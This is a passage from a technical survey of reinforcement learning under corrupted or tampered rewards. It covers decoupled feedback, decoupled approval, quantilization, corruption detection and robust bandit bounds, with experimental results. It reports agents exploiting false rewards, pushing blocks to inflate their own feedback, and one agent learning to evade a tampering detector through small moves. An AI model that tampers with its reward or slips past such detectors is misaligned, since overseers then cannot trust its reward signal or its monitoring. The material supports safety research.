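Theorem 16 describes the worst case. A Bayesian agent minimizes the regret it expects under its own starting probabilities, so it can do well on average if those probabilities match the faults that occur, but it has no protection if they don't. The worst case is also more likely than it sounds, because an agent that searches for high observed rewards will tend to find the states where those rewards are false, as the boat did.

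### Observing a reward from somewhere else

The robot could leave the shower and ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything. The short circuit affects only what its sensor reports in the shower, so it doesn't change the answer the robot hears in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues call this arrangement decoupled feedback. At each step the agent receives the name of a state, which may not be the one it is in, and an observed reward for that state. Any report the agent receives in a corrupt state may be false, whichever state it describes, but reports received in non-corrupt states are correct.

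Everitt and colleagues give an example with two states, rewards of 0 or 1, and at most one corrupt state. Each pair below lists the rewards for states 1 and 2, in that order, and a dash marks a reward the agent cannot observe.

| Feedback | Observed in state 1 | Observed in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, –) | (–, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

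The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, it can therefore exclude only (1, 0), which would make both states corrupt. The pair (0, 0) remains possible because state 2 may be corrupt, and (1, 1) because state 1 may be. With decoupled feedback, any pair other than (0, 1) would mean that both states' reports were false, so the agent can be certain that the true rewards are (0, 1).

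In general, the agent can learn a state's true reward if that reward is observable from at least one safe state, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. One report from a safe state is sufficient. Otherwise, the agent can take a majority vote, because among $2q+1$ reports at most $q$ are false, and the remaining reports, at least $q+1$ of them, are correct and therefore agree. With one corrupt state, this requires three observers. The example above needed only two because they happened to agree. If state 1 had reported (0, 1) and state 2 had reported (0, 0), the agent could not have determined which was corrupt.

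When every state meets this condition, the regret per step of the same Bayesian agent falls to zero in the long run. The agent reasons as it did in Theorem 16, but now it has reports it can compare. The proof does not guarantee that this happens quickly. It assumes the agent moves at random until it has collected every report, and the bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the distance between states. For 25 states, four actions and an expected journey of up to ten steps between any two states, the bound is about 7 × 10¹⁷ steps, although a more directed search could be far quicker.

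Everitt and colleagues think that careful human evaluations can meet the condition, because the agent can receive them in the laboratory. Stories about what people value might also meet it, since an agent can hear them in many places and they can describe almost any state. Watching a person act is less reliable. In one of their examples, the agent always sees a person choose to stay in state 2, yet half the time the two of them end up in state 1. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and often fail, with the agent misreading every attempt because state 2 is corrupt. The agent would observe the same things in either case, and state 1 offers no evidence to tell the two apart.

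Majority voting works only if the errors depend on where the agent is. If the people in every room hold the same false belief about showers, their agreement proves little, as with verifiers that share a weakness. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) describes the same limit for language models that grade other models. When two judges disagree about which answers are correct, at least one has made a mistake, but the disagreement does not reveal which, and both may be wrong even when they agree.

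### Asking about actions the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned decoupled feedback into a practical learning rule. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, then updates its policy using only that rating.

The rule works if tampering adds the same amount to whatever rating the supervisor gives. Let $d$ be the true rating of query $k$, and $c$ the amount that tampering adds. The expected update is

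$$E[(d + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] = E[d\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)] + E[c]\,E[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)]$$

The last term splits into two factors because the action that caused the tampering is independent of the query. The second factor is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so the corruption disappears on average. If the agent instead asked about the action it had just taken, $c$ would be larger after tampering actions and the update would reinforce them.

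Uesato and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated 3D room where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor encoded the agent's feedback, so the agent could raise its score by pushing them. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
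|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning on ratings of its own actions | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning on ratings of independent queries | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient on ratings of its own actions | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient on ratings of independent queries | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

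All of these agents except the two policy-gradient ones use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of adjusting the policy directly. Much of the improvement came from ratings alone. A rating accounts for an action's later consequences, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead and gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. Adding independent queries reduced tampering further under both algorithms.

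The detector was a neural network trained to recognize tampering, and the agent was penalized whenever tampering seemed likely. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that had never trained against it. But the agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without triggering a shutdown in 46 percent of episodes. A trust score can likewise rank rewards well on existing data and still fail once an agent learns to exploit the cases it misjudges.

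The supervisor in these experiments was a network trained on the true rewards, so it was far better than most real supervisors. The proof also does not cover errors that depend on the query. For example, if the supervisor overrates every answer containing "therefore", independent queries will not remove the error.

### Whether an agent uses the evidence

The guarantee for decoupled feedback assumes an agent that draws the right conclusion from its reports and acts on it. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested whether language models do this. In a text game, one of two options pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports each result. The reports are accurate for four rounds, and then the reported results reverse. Either the payouts have swapped or the scorekeeper has begun reporting the opposite of every result, and both cases produce exactly the same text.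 Nik Khah then added one verified record, which gave the true result of a later round beside the scorekeeper's report. Under the rules, a scorekeeper that starts lying never stops, so the record shows which change occurred, just as one safe observer would.

Three models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from the Llama 3.1 family, identified a lying scorekeeper at least 93 percent of the time but were much worse at recognizing an honest one. The largest, with 72 billion parameters, misidentified an honest scorekeeper as lying 38 percent of the time even when nothing had changed and the record matched the report. The model could interpret the question, because it answered perfectly when the prompt stated what had happened. When the payouts had swapped, its error rate on honest scorekeepers rose to 58 percent, but this figure is weaker evidence because the model sometimes erred in that case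 even when the prompt contained the answer.

The models also usually failed to act on correct diagnoses. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah asked them which of two new options gave a reward, given reports from the same scorekeeper. When they had correctly identified a liar, the Qwen models reversed its report at most 20 percent of the time, and the Llama model did so less than half the time.

These models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. Newer models that reason first might do much better. Still, the experiment shows that evidence sufficient for a Bayesian agent may not be enough for a trained one. It also shows that excessive suspicion is a failure, because an agent that acted on a false accusation would invert correct rewards.

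### Choosing at random among good options

An agent with no second source of evidence can still prepare for unfavorable possibilities. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call all the reward functions that fit the available feedback the "feasible set", and they look for the choice whose worst-case performance across that set is best. Their algorithm covers one task, judging which of two policies is preferable.

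Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a simpler precaution. The agent picks at random among all options that are good enough, instead of taking the one with the highest observed reward. In Everitt and colleagues' version, it visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, draws one at random and stays there. A Bayesian agent fails in Theorem 16 because its one preferred state is corrupt in some possible world. A quantilizing agent has no single preferred state, so a few corrupt states can affect only a few of the possible draws.

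The guarantee follows from counting. Suppose that $N$ states pass the threshold and at most $q$ of them are corrupt. The agent draws a sound state with probability at least $1 - q/N$, and a sound state is worth at least δ. Its true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta(1 - q/N)$ on average. In the easy environments described above, with $|S|$ states in total, the best threshold is $\delta = 1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}$, which limits the regret per step to

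$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

With two corrupt states among 100, the bound is about 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the Bayesian agent. The protection weakens quickly as the share of corrupt states grows, and the bound reaches 0.75 when a quarter of them are corrupt.

Everitt and colleagues tried the method in a small gridworld, where the agent moves from tile to tile. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, the average true rewards were as follows.

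| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, where its observed reward averaged about 0.92. With four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents observed almost the same reward but earned at least about 70 times as much true reward. An agent choosing at random among four goal tiles and one corrupt tile should pick a goal tile four times in five and average 0.72 in true reward, close to the measured values. The standard deviations, between 0.32 and 0.39, are also consistent with most runs succeeding and some earning almost nothing. With one goal tile, the same calculation predicts 0.45,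 but the agents with the two higher thresholds earned far less, a shortfall that the method's definition does not explain.

Softmax Q-learning also chooses at random, favoring actions with higher estimated value, but this helped it little. Everitt and colleagues explain the difference with a case in which one action leads to a good state and many actions lead to a corrupt one. Choosing randomly among the actions usually leads to the corrupt state, whereas choosing randomly between the two states gives each an equal chance.

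In most real tasks, an agent cannot stay in one good state forever, so Everitt and colleagues extend quantilization to whole policies. They require the candidate policies to earn their reward in different states, because otherwise the agent might choose at random among many routes to the same lagoon. The extended method has to estimate the value of every policy that follows a fixed rule in each state, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

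Later assessments have been mixed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to drawing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, which is safe without inspecting any apple, but raises the question of where a trustworthy heap would come from. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting how strongly a system optimizes would significantly reduce performance, because such limits restrict useful as well as harmful planning. It suggests that the limits are probably not worth this loss.

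The method also works only when sound options outnumber corrupt ones, and on the hardest problems they often don't. In the earlier example, where the model answered a prompt correctly only 2 percent of the time, about 8 percent of the accepted answers were right, so a random choice among them would be wrong about 92 percent of the time.

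## Guarantees when the amount of corruption is limited

A designer who cannot check every reward may still know something about the errors. False rewards might stand out from the rewards around them, or the total size of the errors might be limited. Researchers have proved guarantees under each assumption, and either one can rule out the mirrored worlds behind the No Free Lunch theorem.

### Rewards that stand out from their neighbors

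Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true rewards change gradually. The designer supplies a distance between every two states, and true rewards never differ by more than that distance:

$$|R^*(x) - R^*(y)| \le \mathrm{dist}(x,y)$$

Two states conflict if their observed rewards break this rule. Sound states never conflict with each other, so every conflict involves at least one corrupt state. Corruption is "spiky" if at least one state is sound and each corrupt state has more conflicts with sound states than any sound state has in total.

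The detection algorithm ranks all states by number of conflicts, highest first. It works down the list, marking each state as corrupt if it conflicts with any unmarked state, and stops at the first state that doesn't. Under the spiky condition, all corrupt states are at the top of the list and each conflicts with some sound state, so the algorithm marks them all. The remaining states are all sound and don't conflict with each other, so the algorithm stops there.

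Mancuso and colleagues tested this in a five-by-five gridworld, with the goal in one corner and the agent starting in the opposite one. True rewards fall from 10 at the goal to 6 at the far edges, and the distance between two tiles is the number of moves between them. The two remaining corners show a reward of 11, but their true reward is 6. Each of these corners conflicts with eight sound tiles, while no sound tile has more than two conflicts, so the algorithm marks both corners and stops. The agent then replaces each marked reward with the lowest value consistent with the sound rewards. A sound tile worth 7 lies one move from each false corner, so the corner must be worth at least 6, which is its true reward.

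PPO trained on the observed rewards went to a corner with a false reward and earned a true reward of 48. With corruption detection, it earned 64, as much as PPO trained on the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000. The proof that this method finds the best policy assumes that some optimal policy avoids every corrupt state. In a second gridworld that violated this assumption, the agent still earned 64, again with about twice as much data. Mancuso and colleagues caution that these episode counts are noisy.

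The method would fail on a wide lagoon, where many adjacent states show false rewards. For example, a long row of states one step apart might all have a true reward of 0, while ten adjacent states show a reward of 3. The corrupt state at either edge conflicts with the two nearest sound states, but the sound state next to it also conflicts with two corrupt states, so counting conflicts cannot identify the false reward. The six corrupt states in the middle have no conflicts. The method therefore finds only isolated false rewards, and only if the designer has chosen a suitable distance.

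### A budget for false rewards

The other approach makes no assumption about where false rewards occur and limits their total size. Researchers first studied it in bandits, reinforcement-learning problems with a single state and $K$ actions, known as arms. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, imagine an adversary who may alter rewards over $T$ rounds, as a competitor might with fraudulent clicks on advertisements. The corruption budget $C$ limits the sum of the largest change in each round:

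$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a |\tilde r_t(a) - r^*_t(a)| \le C$$

From here on, $C$ is this number, not the corruption function of the previous section. Changing a reward from 0 to 1 uses 1 unit of the adversary's budget, and the adversary can make its changes at any time.

Without corruption, a good bandit algorithm has regret of about $\sum_a 1/\Delta_a$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The gap $\Delta_a$ is the difference in average true reward between the best arm and arm $a$, and the sum covers all arms except the best. But many such algorithms base their decisions on a few early observations. One of them, active arm elimination, tries the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm whose average is clearly too low. An adversary who corrupts roughly the first $\log T$ rounds can make it drop the best arm. If the next best arm's average reward is 0.1 lower, the agent then loses an average of 0.1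 in every remaining round.

Lykouris and colleagues run several elimination algorithms in parallel and use the more cautious ones less often. An algorithm that acts in one round out of every $C$ encounters about one unit of corruption on average, which does it little harm. However, it also needs $C$ times as many rounds to recognize a bad arm, and the faster algorithms may keep choosing that arm in the meantime. The regret is therefore about $KC$ times the regret without corruption:

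$$\tilde O\left(KC\sum_a \frac{1}{\Delta_a}\right)$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ means that the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, turned the multiplicative cost into an additive one:

$$\tilde O\left(KC + \sum_a \frac{1}{\Delta_a}\right)$$

With ten arms, gaps of 0.1 and a budget of 100, the first formula gives 90,000 and the second 1,090.

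Their algorithm works in epochs of increasing length. An arm that did badly in one epoch gets fewer tries in the next, but always some. The algorithm plans each epoch using only the reward averages from the one before. If the adversary adds $C_m$ of corruption during an epoch of $N_m$ rounds, each arm's average shifts by at most about $2C_m/N_m$. The next epoch is at most $4K$ times as long, so the extra loss there is on the order of $KC_m$, and the effect shrinks quickly in later epochs. Summed over all epochs, the extra loss is on the order of $KC$, where $C$ is the total corruption. Zhang and colleagues keep trust above zero for a similar reason.

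Newer algorithms remove the factor $K$. In Gupta and colleagues' method, the length of an epoch depends on observed rewards, so the adversary can influence it. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) fixes the lengths in advance, which reduces $KC$ to $C$ but adds a term that does not grow with $T$. *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) proves a bound of $\log T + C$ when the gaps and number of arms are fixed. It also cites a proof that no algorithm can avoid a loss proportional to $C$ in the worst case.

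Lykouris and colleagues measure regret using the rewards after corruption, while Gupta and colleagues use average true rewards. In a bandit, this choice matters little because corruption can change the total reward for any sequence of arms by at most $C$.

### From bandits to full reinforcement learning

With many states, an adversary can also corrupt the transitions between them, and the agent must learn those transitions to plan ahead. Simply dropping bad actions no longer works, because the regret of that approach can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019), in *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, gave the first guarantees for this setting. Their $C$ is the number of corrupted episodes. In terms of $C$ and the number of episodes $T$ alone, their regret is about

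$$(1+C)\sqrt{T} + C^2$$

Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduced this to

$$\sqrt{T} + C$$

for problems with a finite number of states and actions. If the best policy is clearly better than the second best, a smaller term that depends on that gap replaces $\sqrt{T}$. Their method does not need to know $C$. It runs several algorithms, each of which assumes a different budget, and does nearly as well as the best of them. Their $C$ adds up the size of the changes instead of counting episodes, but the improvement is large either way. With a million episodes, each worth at most 1, and $C = 1{,}000$, the older formula gives about two million, which is more than the agent could possibly lose. The newer one gives 2,000.

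*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a regret bound of the form $U + \sqrt{UC}$, plus smaller terms, where $U$ grows only as $\log^2 T$. For large $C$, this appears to be better than a bound with a corruption term of $C$. But such bounds depend heavily on how regret is defined. Wei and colleagues discuss an earlier bound of the same form that used a different definition, and under their own definition they list its corruption term as $C$.

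### Learning less from unfamiliar actions

Bandit algorithms that treat each action separately are impractical for problems with thousands of possible actions. A linear bandit instead describes each action by a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, and assumes that its average true reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta \cdot x$. The agent estimates $\theta$ by regression on past rewards. A false reward does the most harm when the action is unlike anything the agent has tried, because few other observations can outweigh it.

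He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore reduce the weight of such observations. In each round, the agent chooses the action with the highest estimated reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. It then computes how uncertain it was about the chosen action $x_t$:

$$u_t = \sqrt{x_t^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} x_t}, \qquad \Sigma_t = \lambda I + \sum_{i<t} w_i x_i x_i^\top$$

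The matrix $\Sigma_t$ records how much weighted experience the agent has in each direction, and λ is a small constant that represents its starting point. The new observation enters the regression with weight

$$w_t = \min\left\{1, \frac{\alpha}{u_t}\right\}$$

where α is a threshold. Familiar actions get full weight, and unfamiliar ones get less. The agent thus seeks out uncertain actions but learns cautiously from them. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, describe the bonus as encouraging uncertainty and the weights as punishing it.

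Suppose there are two actions, each with its own unknown average reward, and let λ = 1 and α = 0.1. The agent has tried one action 99 times at full weight and has never tried the other. The adversary now adds 1 to one reward.

| | Familiar action | New action |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty $u$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight $w$ | 1 | 0.1 |
| Error in the estimate without weights | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Error in the estimate with weights | 0.01 | 0.09 |

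Without weights, the adversary would do about 50 times as much damage by corrupting the new action. With weights, the ratio falls to about 9. The proof uses the product $w \times u$, which is 0.1 for both actions. This product can never exceed α, so a budget of $C$ can add at most $\alpha C$ to the regression error when that error is measured relative to the agent's uncertainty. He and colleagues set α roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d}/C$. The corruption then adds about as much error as ordinary noise does, and the regret is

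$$\tilde O(d\sqrt{T} + dC)$$

Earlier methods without these weights had to widen their error margins by about $C$, which led to a term of $dC\sqrt{T}$. No algorithm can improve on the new bound in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

The weights depend on which actions the agent has tried, not on the reward it has just received, so they do not identify false rewards. A sound reward for the new action also gets a weight of 0.1, which slows learning. In the example, the agent would need about 180 tries of the new action, instead of 99, to become as certain about it as about the familiar one. The weights are also not calibrated, since every reward with a weight of 0.1 would be correct in a run without corruption.

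Ye and colleagues extend the method to nonlinear models and to full reinforcement learning. They measure uncertainty about a new action by how much models that fit the past data about equally well can disagree about it. The regret again has one term that grows with $\sqrt{T}$ and another proportional to $C$. Both also depend on the eluder dimension, which measures how long a sequence of inputs can keep providing new information about the model. The proof requires the agent to solve the weighted regression exactly and to favor uncertain actions, so it gives no guarantee for trust weights in PPO or GRPO.

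Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, solve a harder version in which the true rewards can also change from round to round. Algorithms for that problem usually divide each observed reward by the probability of the chosen action. If the agent chooses an action once in 100 rounds, a false reward of 1 counts as 100, and an adversary can wait for those rounds. Di and Gu replace this division with an estimate whose sensitivity they control separately for each action. For $K$ actions, their regret is

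$$\tilde O(\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC)$$

The previous best bound had $\sqrt{d^3T}$ as its first term. The new method still requires $C$ to be known. It also covers continuous action sets, but the computation then grows exponentially with $d$.

### When the budget is unknown

The threshold α depends on $C$, which an agent rarely knows. He et al. show that the agent can use an estimate $\bar C$ instead. If $C$ is no larger than $\bar C$, the regret is about $d\sqrt{T} + d\bar C$. If $C$ is larger, the agent may lose a constant amount in every round. Setting $\bar C = \sqrt{T}$ protects against any $C$ up to $\sqrt{T}$ without increasing the order of the regret when there is no corruption.

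No algorithm can avoid this trade-off if the adversary sees each action before changing its reward. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 0.5, and action 2 gives 0.3 in one world and 0.7 in another. In the second world, the adversary subtracts 0.4 whenever the agent tries action 2, which makes the two worlds look the same to the agent. If an agent loses at most 1,000 over a million rounds in the first world, compared with always taking the better action, it can try action 2 at most 5,000 times. The adversary therefore needs to subtract at most 2,000 in total to deceive it, and the same agent loses at least 199,000 in the second world. An agent that performs better without corruption explores less, so it takes less corruption to mislead it.

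An adversary that must commit to its changes before the agent acts has a harder task, because it has to use some of its budget in every round in which the agent might try action 2. Wei and colleagues' method for unknown budgets assumes this weaker adversary. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the method to bandits whose available actions change over time, and draws the same distinction between the two adversaries.

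### When the bias never ends

The additive bounds are most useful for temporary faults. If a fault adds 500 units of corruption and then ends, and $d = 10$, the corruption term is about 5,000. Over a million rounds that averages 0.005 per round, and the average keeps falling as $T$ grows. But the bound limits only the total loss, so it can't be used to determine how soon the agent performs well again after the fault.

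A persistent bias adds to $C$ in every round. If each reward can be wrong by ε, then $C = \varepsilon T$ and the bound of He and colleagues becomes

$$\tilde O(d\sqrt{T} + d\varepsilon T)$$

Dividing the bound by $T$ leaves a loss of about $d\varepsilon$ per round, however long the agent learns. With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this loss is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Algorithms designed for small constant errors reduce the loss to about $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, or 0.32 here, but do not eliminate it. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) notes that the best bounds for corrupted reinforcement learning can also grow in proportion to the length of training.

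Corruption keeps growing while the boat circles the lagoon, because every lap adds more false reward. He and colleagues count only the corruption in rewards that the agent receives, so $C$ would stay small if the boat left early. But their theorem cannot prove that the boat will leave, because it already assumes a limit on $C$.

The budget also doesn't measure whether errors favor the wrong behavior. The verifier that reverses one verdict in five at random has a $C$ of at least about $0.2T$, so the bound is as uninformative as it is for the lagoon, even though the verifier's errors average out. A large $C$ therefore removes the guarantee but doesn't show that learning will fail.

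## Experiments with agents that model the corruption

Errors that use up a large corruption budget may still follow a regular pattern that an agent can estimate and try to undo. Researchers have tested three ways to do this, using video games and simulated robots: averaging the observed rewards, inverting a table of error rates, and looking for the most common reward.

A modified version of the boat race makes the methods easy to compare. The boat can race fast, race slowly or circle in the lagoon, for true rewards of 10, 5 and 0. The game shows a true 10 as 0 in 40 percent of cases, and a true 5 as 10 in 40 percent. It shows a true 0 correctly everywhere except in the lagoon, where it always shows 10. The errors in the racing rewards are random because they depend only on the true reward, while the lagoon's error is systematic because it also depends on where the boat is.

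### Averaging the observed rewards

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network $\hat R$ to predict the observed reward in each state. The network minimizes the squared error

$$\left(\tilde r_t - \hat R(s_t)\right)^2$$

The agent then updates its value estimates using the prediction instead of the raw reward, moving $V(s_t)$ toward $\hat R(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$. If the reward also depends on the action, the network must take the action as an input.

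The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average observed reward. An average of $N$ independent observations has $1/N$ of the variance of a single one, so the agent learns from a steadier signal. But the network also learns any error that does not cancel out. In the boat example, the average observed reward is 6 for fast racing, 7 for slow racing and 10 for the lagoon. The agent would prefer slow racing to fast racing and the lagoon to both, and more data would make it more certain. Random errors can therefore reverse a ranking when there are more than two reward levels, even if each racing reward is right 60 percent of the time.

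Romoff and colleagues tested only errors that are not systematic and that preserve the ranking of average rewards. They added normally distributed noise with an average of zero, replaced some rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1, or set some rewards to zero. The added noise leaves every average unchanged, and each of the other two errors shrinks every average by the same factor.

The main tests used four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the running HalfCheetah and the robot arm Reacher. The baselines were ordinary PPO and a version whose value network also learned to predict rewards. With 40 percent of rewards replaced at random, reward estimation beat the better baseline by an average of 557 percent. Without noise it did about 8 percent worse, presumably because the agent had to learn to estimate rewards it could have observed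 directly.

These percentages exaggerate some of the gains. Romoff and colleagues divided each gain by the baseline's lead over a random policy, which is tiny when noise keeps the baseline from learning much. In the video game Pong, for example, the better baseline scored −20.4 at one noise level, a random policy scored −20.7, and reward estimation scored −15.1. By their measure, this is a gain of 1,883 percent, although the score is still far below the 9.9 that the same agent achieved without noise. The gain in Breakout was more substantial. Under the strongest noise, reward estimation scored 210 and the better baseline 11, compared with about 270 for both without noise.

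*The Distributional Reward Critic Architecture for Perturbed-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhu and Perrault, 2024) found much smaller gains from reward estimation in a later MuJoCo test. The test also replaced 40 percent of rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. On HalfCheetah, where Romoff and colleagues had reported a gain of 2,044 percent, ordinary PPO scored 2,928 and reward estimation 2,825. Reward estimation helped noticeably only on Walker2d, where it scored 2,202 against PPO's 1,776. Chen and colleagues trained for two million steps instead of one million, which gives random errors more time to average out. Differences in the code may also have mattered.

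Zhang and colleagues use the same kind of corruption, at a rate of 30 percent, in the experiment that the phrase "calibrated skepticism" comes from. When Chen and colleagues tested ordinary PPO at that rate, it did as well on HalfCheetah as with clean rewards, and about 18 percent worse on Walker2d. An agent's success under this corruption is therefore weak evidence that its trust weights help, unless ordinary PPO does clearly worse on the same task.

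### Inverting the error rates

Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, aimed at errors that averaging cannot remove. They describe the corruption by a confusion matrix, a table whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability that a true reward at level $j$ appears as level $k$. Their method extends the correction for binary rewards to any number of levels. If $R$ lists the possible true rewards, the corrected rewards are

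$$\hat R = C^{-1}R$$

Here $C$ is the confusion matrix, and the agent replaces each observed level with the matching entry of $\hat R$.

Suppose rewards are −1 or +1. The agent sees a true −1 as +1 in 10 percent of cases and a true +1 as −1 in 30 percent. With the lower reward listed first, the calculation is

$$\hat R = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-1.33\\ 2\end{pmatrix}$$

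An observed −1 becomes −1.33 and an observed +1 becomes 2. As with rewards of 0 and 1, the corrected values match the true rewards on average. The matrix's determinant is 0.6, which equals J for these error rates.

The entries of the inverse grow rapidly as the determinant approaches zero, where the matrix has no inverse. If 49 percent of rewards flip in each direction, the determinant is 0.02 and the corrected rewards are −50 and +50. They still average to the true reward of −1 or +1, but the agent needs about 250,000 observations of an action to estimate its average reward with a typical error of 0.1, compared with at most about 230 in the first example. A small error in the matrix can also reverse the sign of the corrected rewards. If the agent estimates the flip rate at 51 percent instead of 49, the determinant becomes negative and an observed −1 turns into +50.

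Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a known, invertible matrix still converges to the best policy, and that the amount of data it needs grows at most with the inverse square of the matrix's determinant. They suggest mixing the corrected rewards with the raw ones to reduce variance, although this adds some bias.

An agent that does not know the matrix has to estimate it. For each combination of state and action, Wang and colleagues' agent collects repeated observations of the reward and treats the most common value as the true one. It counts how often the observed rewards differ from that value and pools these counts across all states and actions. This works only if the true reward for each state and action is fixed, since otherwise the agent cannot tell real variation from error. The true reward must also be the one observed most often. In games with images as input, exact repeats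 are rare, so the agent treats each group of adjacent frames as one state.

The tests covered CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Pendulum, where it holds a pendulum upright, and several Atari games. A noise weight between 0 and 1 controlled the error rates. In CartPole, where the highest score was 200, a deep Q-learning agent at a noise weight of 0.7 scored 17 without correction, 186 with the known matrix and 189 with an estimated one. Wang and colleagues also tried averaging noisy CartPole rewards without correcting them, but these agents generally failed to find the best policy. Averaging after the correction often sped up learning, which is consistent with the matrix removing bias and averaging reducing the variance that the matrix adds.

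In five Atari games, PPO with an estimated matrix improved on PPO with noisy rewards by 81 percent at a noise weight of 0.3. This figure matches the increase in total points across the five games, so it mostly reflects the games with large scores. Carnival accounted for about 70 percent of the increase, while the score in Phoenix barely changed and the score in Seaquest fell.

Chen and colleagues' retest was less favorable. In CartPole with 10 percent of rewards corrupted, correction with the estimated matrix scored 340, compared with 394 for uncorrected deep Q-learning. At 40 percent, both scored 252. In Pendulum with 90 percent of rewards corrupted, even the true matrix gave −1,192, worse than the −786 without correction. A nearly singular matrix could explain this. Pendulum had 17 reward levels, and if the errors were spread evenly over the 16 wrong ones, the correction would magnify differences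 between rewards about 23 times. The method also has a scaling constant that strongly affects its results, so the matrix may not be the only cause.

Every error that Wang and colleagues tested is random in the sense used here, because the error rates depend only on the true reward. They call the errors biased, and some do favor particular wrong levels. A matrix cannot represent a state whose reward is always wrong. In the boat example, a matrix with the correct rates for the racing rewards turns an observed 10 into 16.7, so that fast racing averages 10 after the correction. The lagoon's observed reward is always 10, so its corrected reward is always 16.7. The correction restores the order of the two racing rewards but also makes the lagoon more attractive.

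An agent that estimated the matrix would still miss the problem. The most common reward in the lagoon is 10, so the agent would accept 10 as the true reward, count every lagoon observation as correct, and treat those observations as further evidence that the rewards are reliable.

### Looking for the most common reward

The distributional reward critic combines features of both earlier methods. Chen and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and published a revised version as *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2025). Like reward estimation, the critic trains a network to predict the observed reward, but the network predicts a probability for each reward level instead of an average. The agent learns from the most probable level.

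The method divides the range of rewards into intervals of equal length. Suppose each interval is 2 wide and the agent observes a reward of 7.4, which lies in the interval from 6 to 8. If the network assigns the highest probability to the interval from 2 to 4 for this state and action, the agent shifts the reward down by two intervals, to 3.4. This recovers the true reward exactly if the corruption moves rewards by whole intervals, as it did in the main tests.

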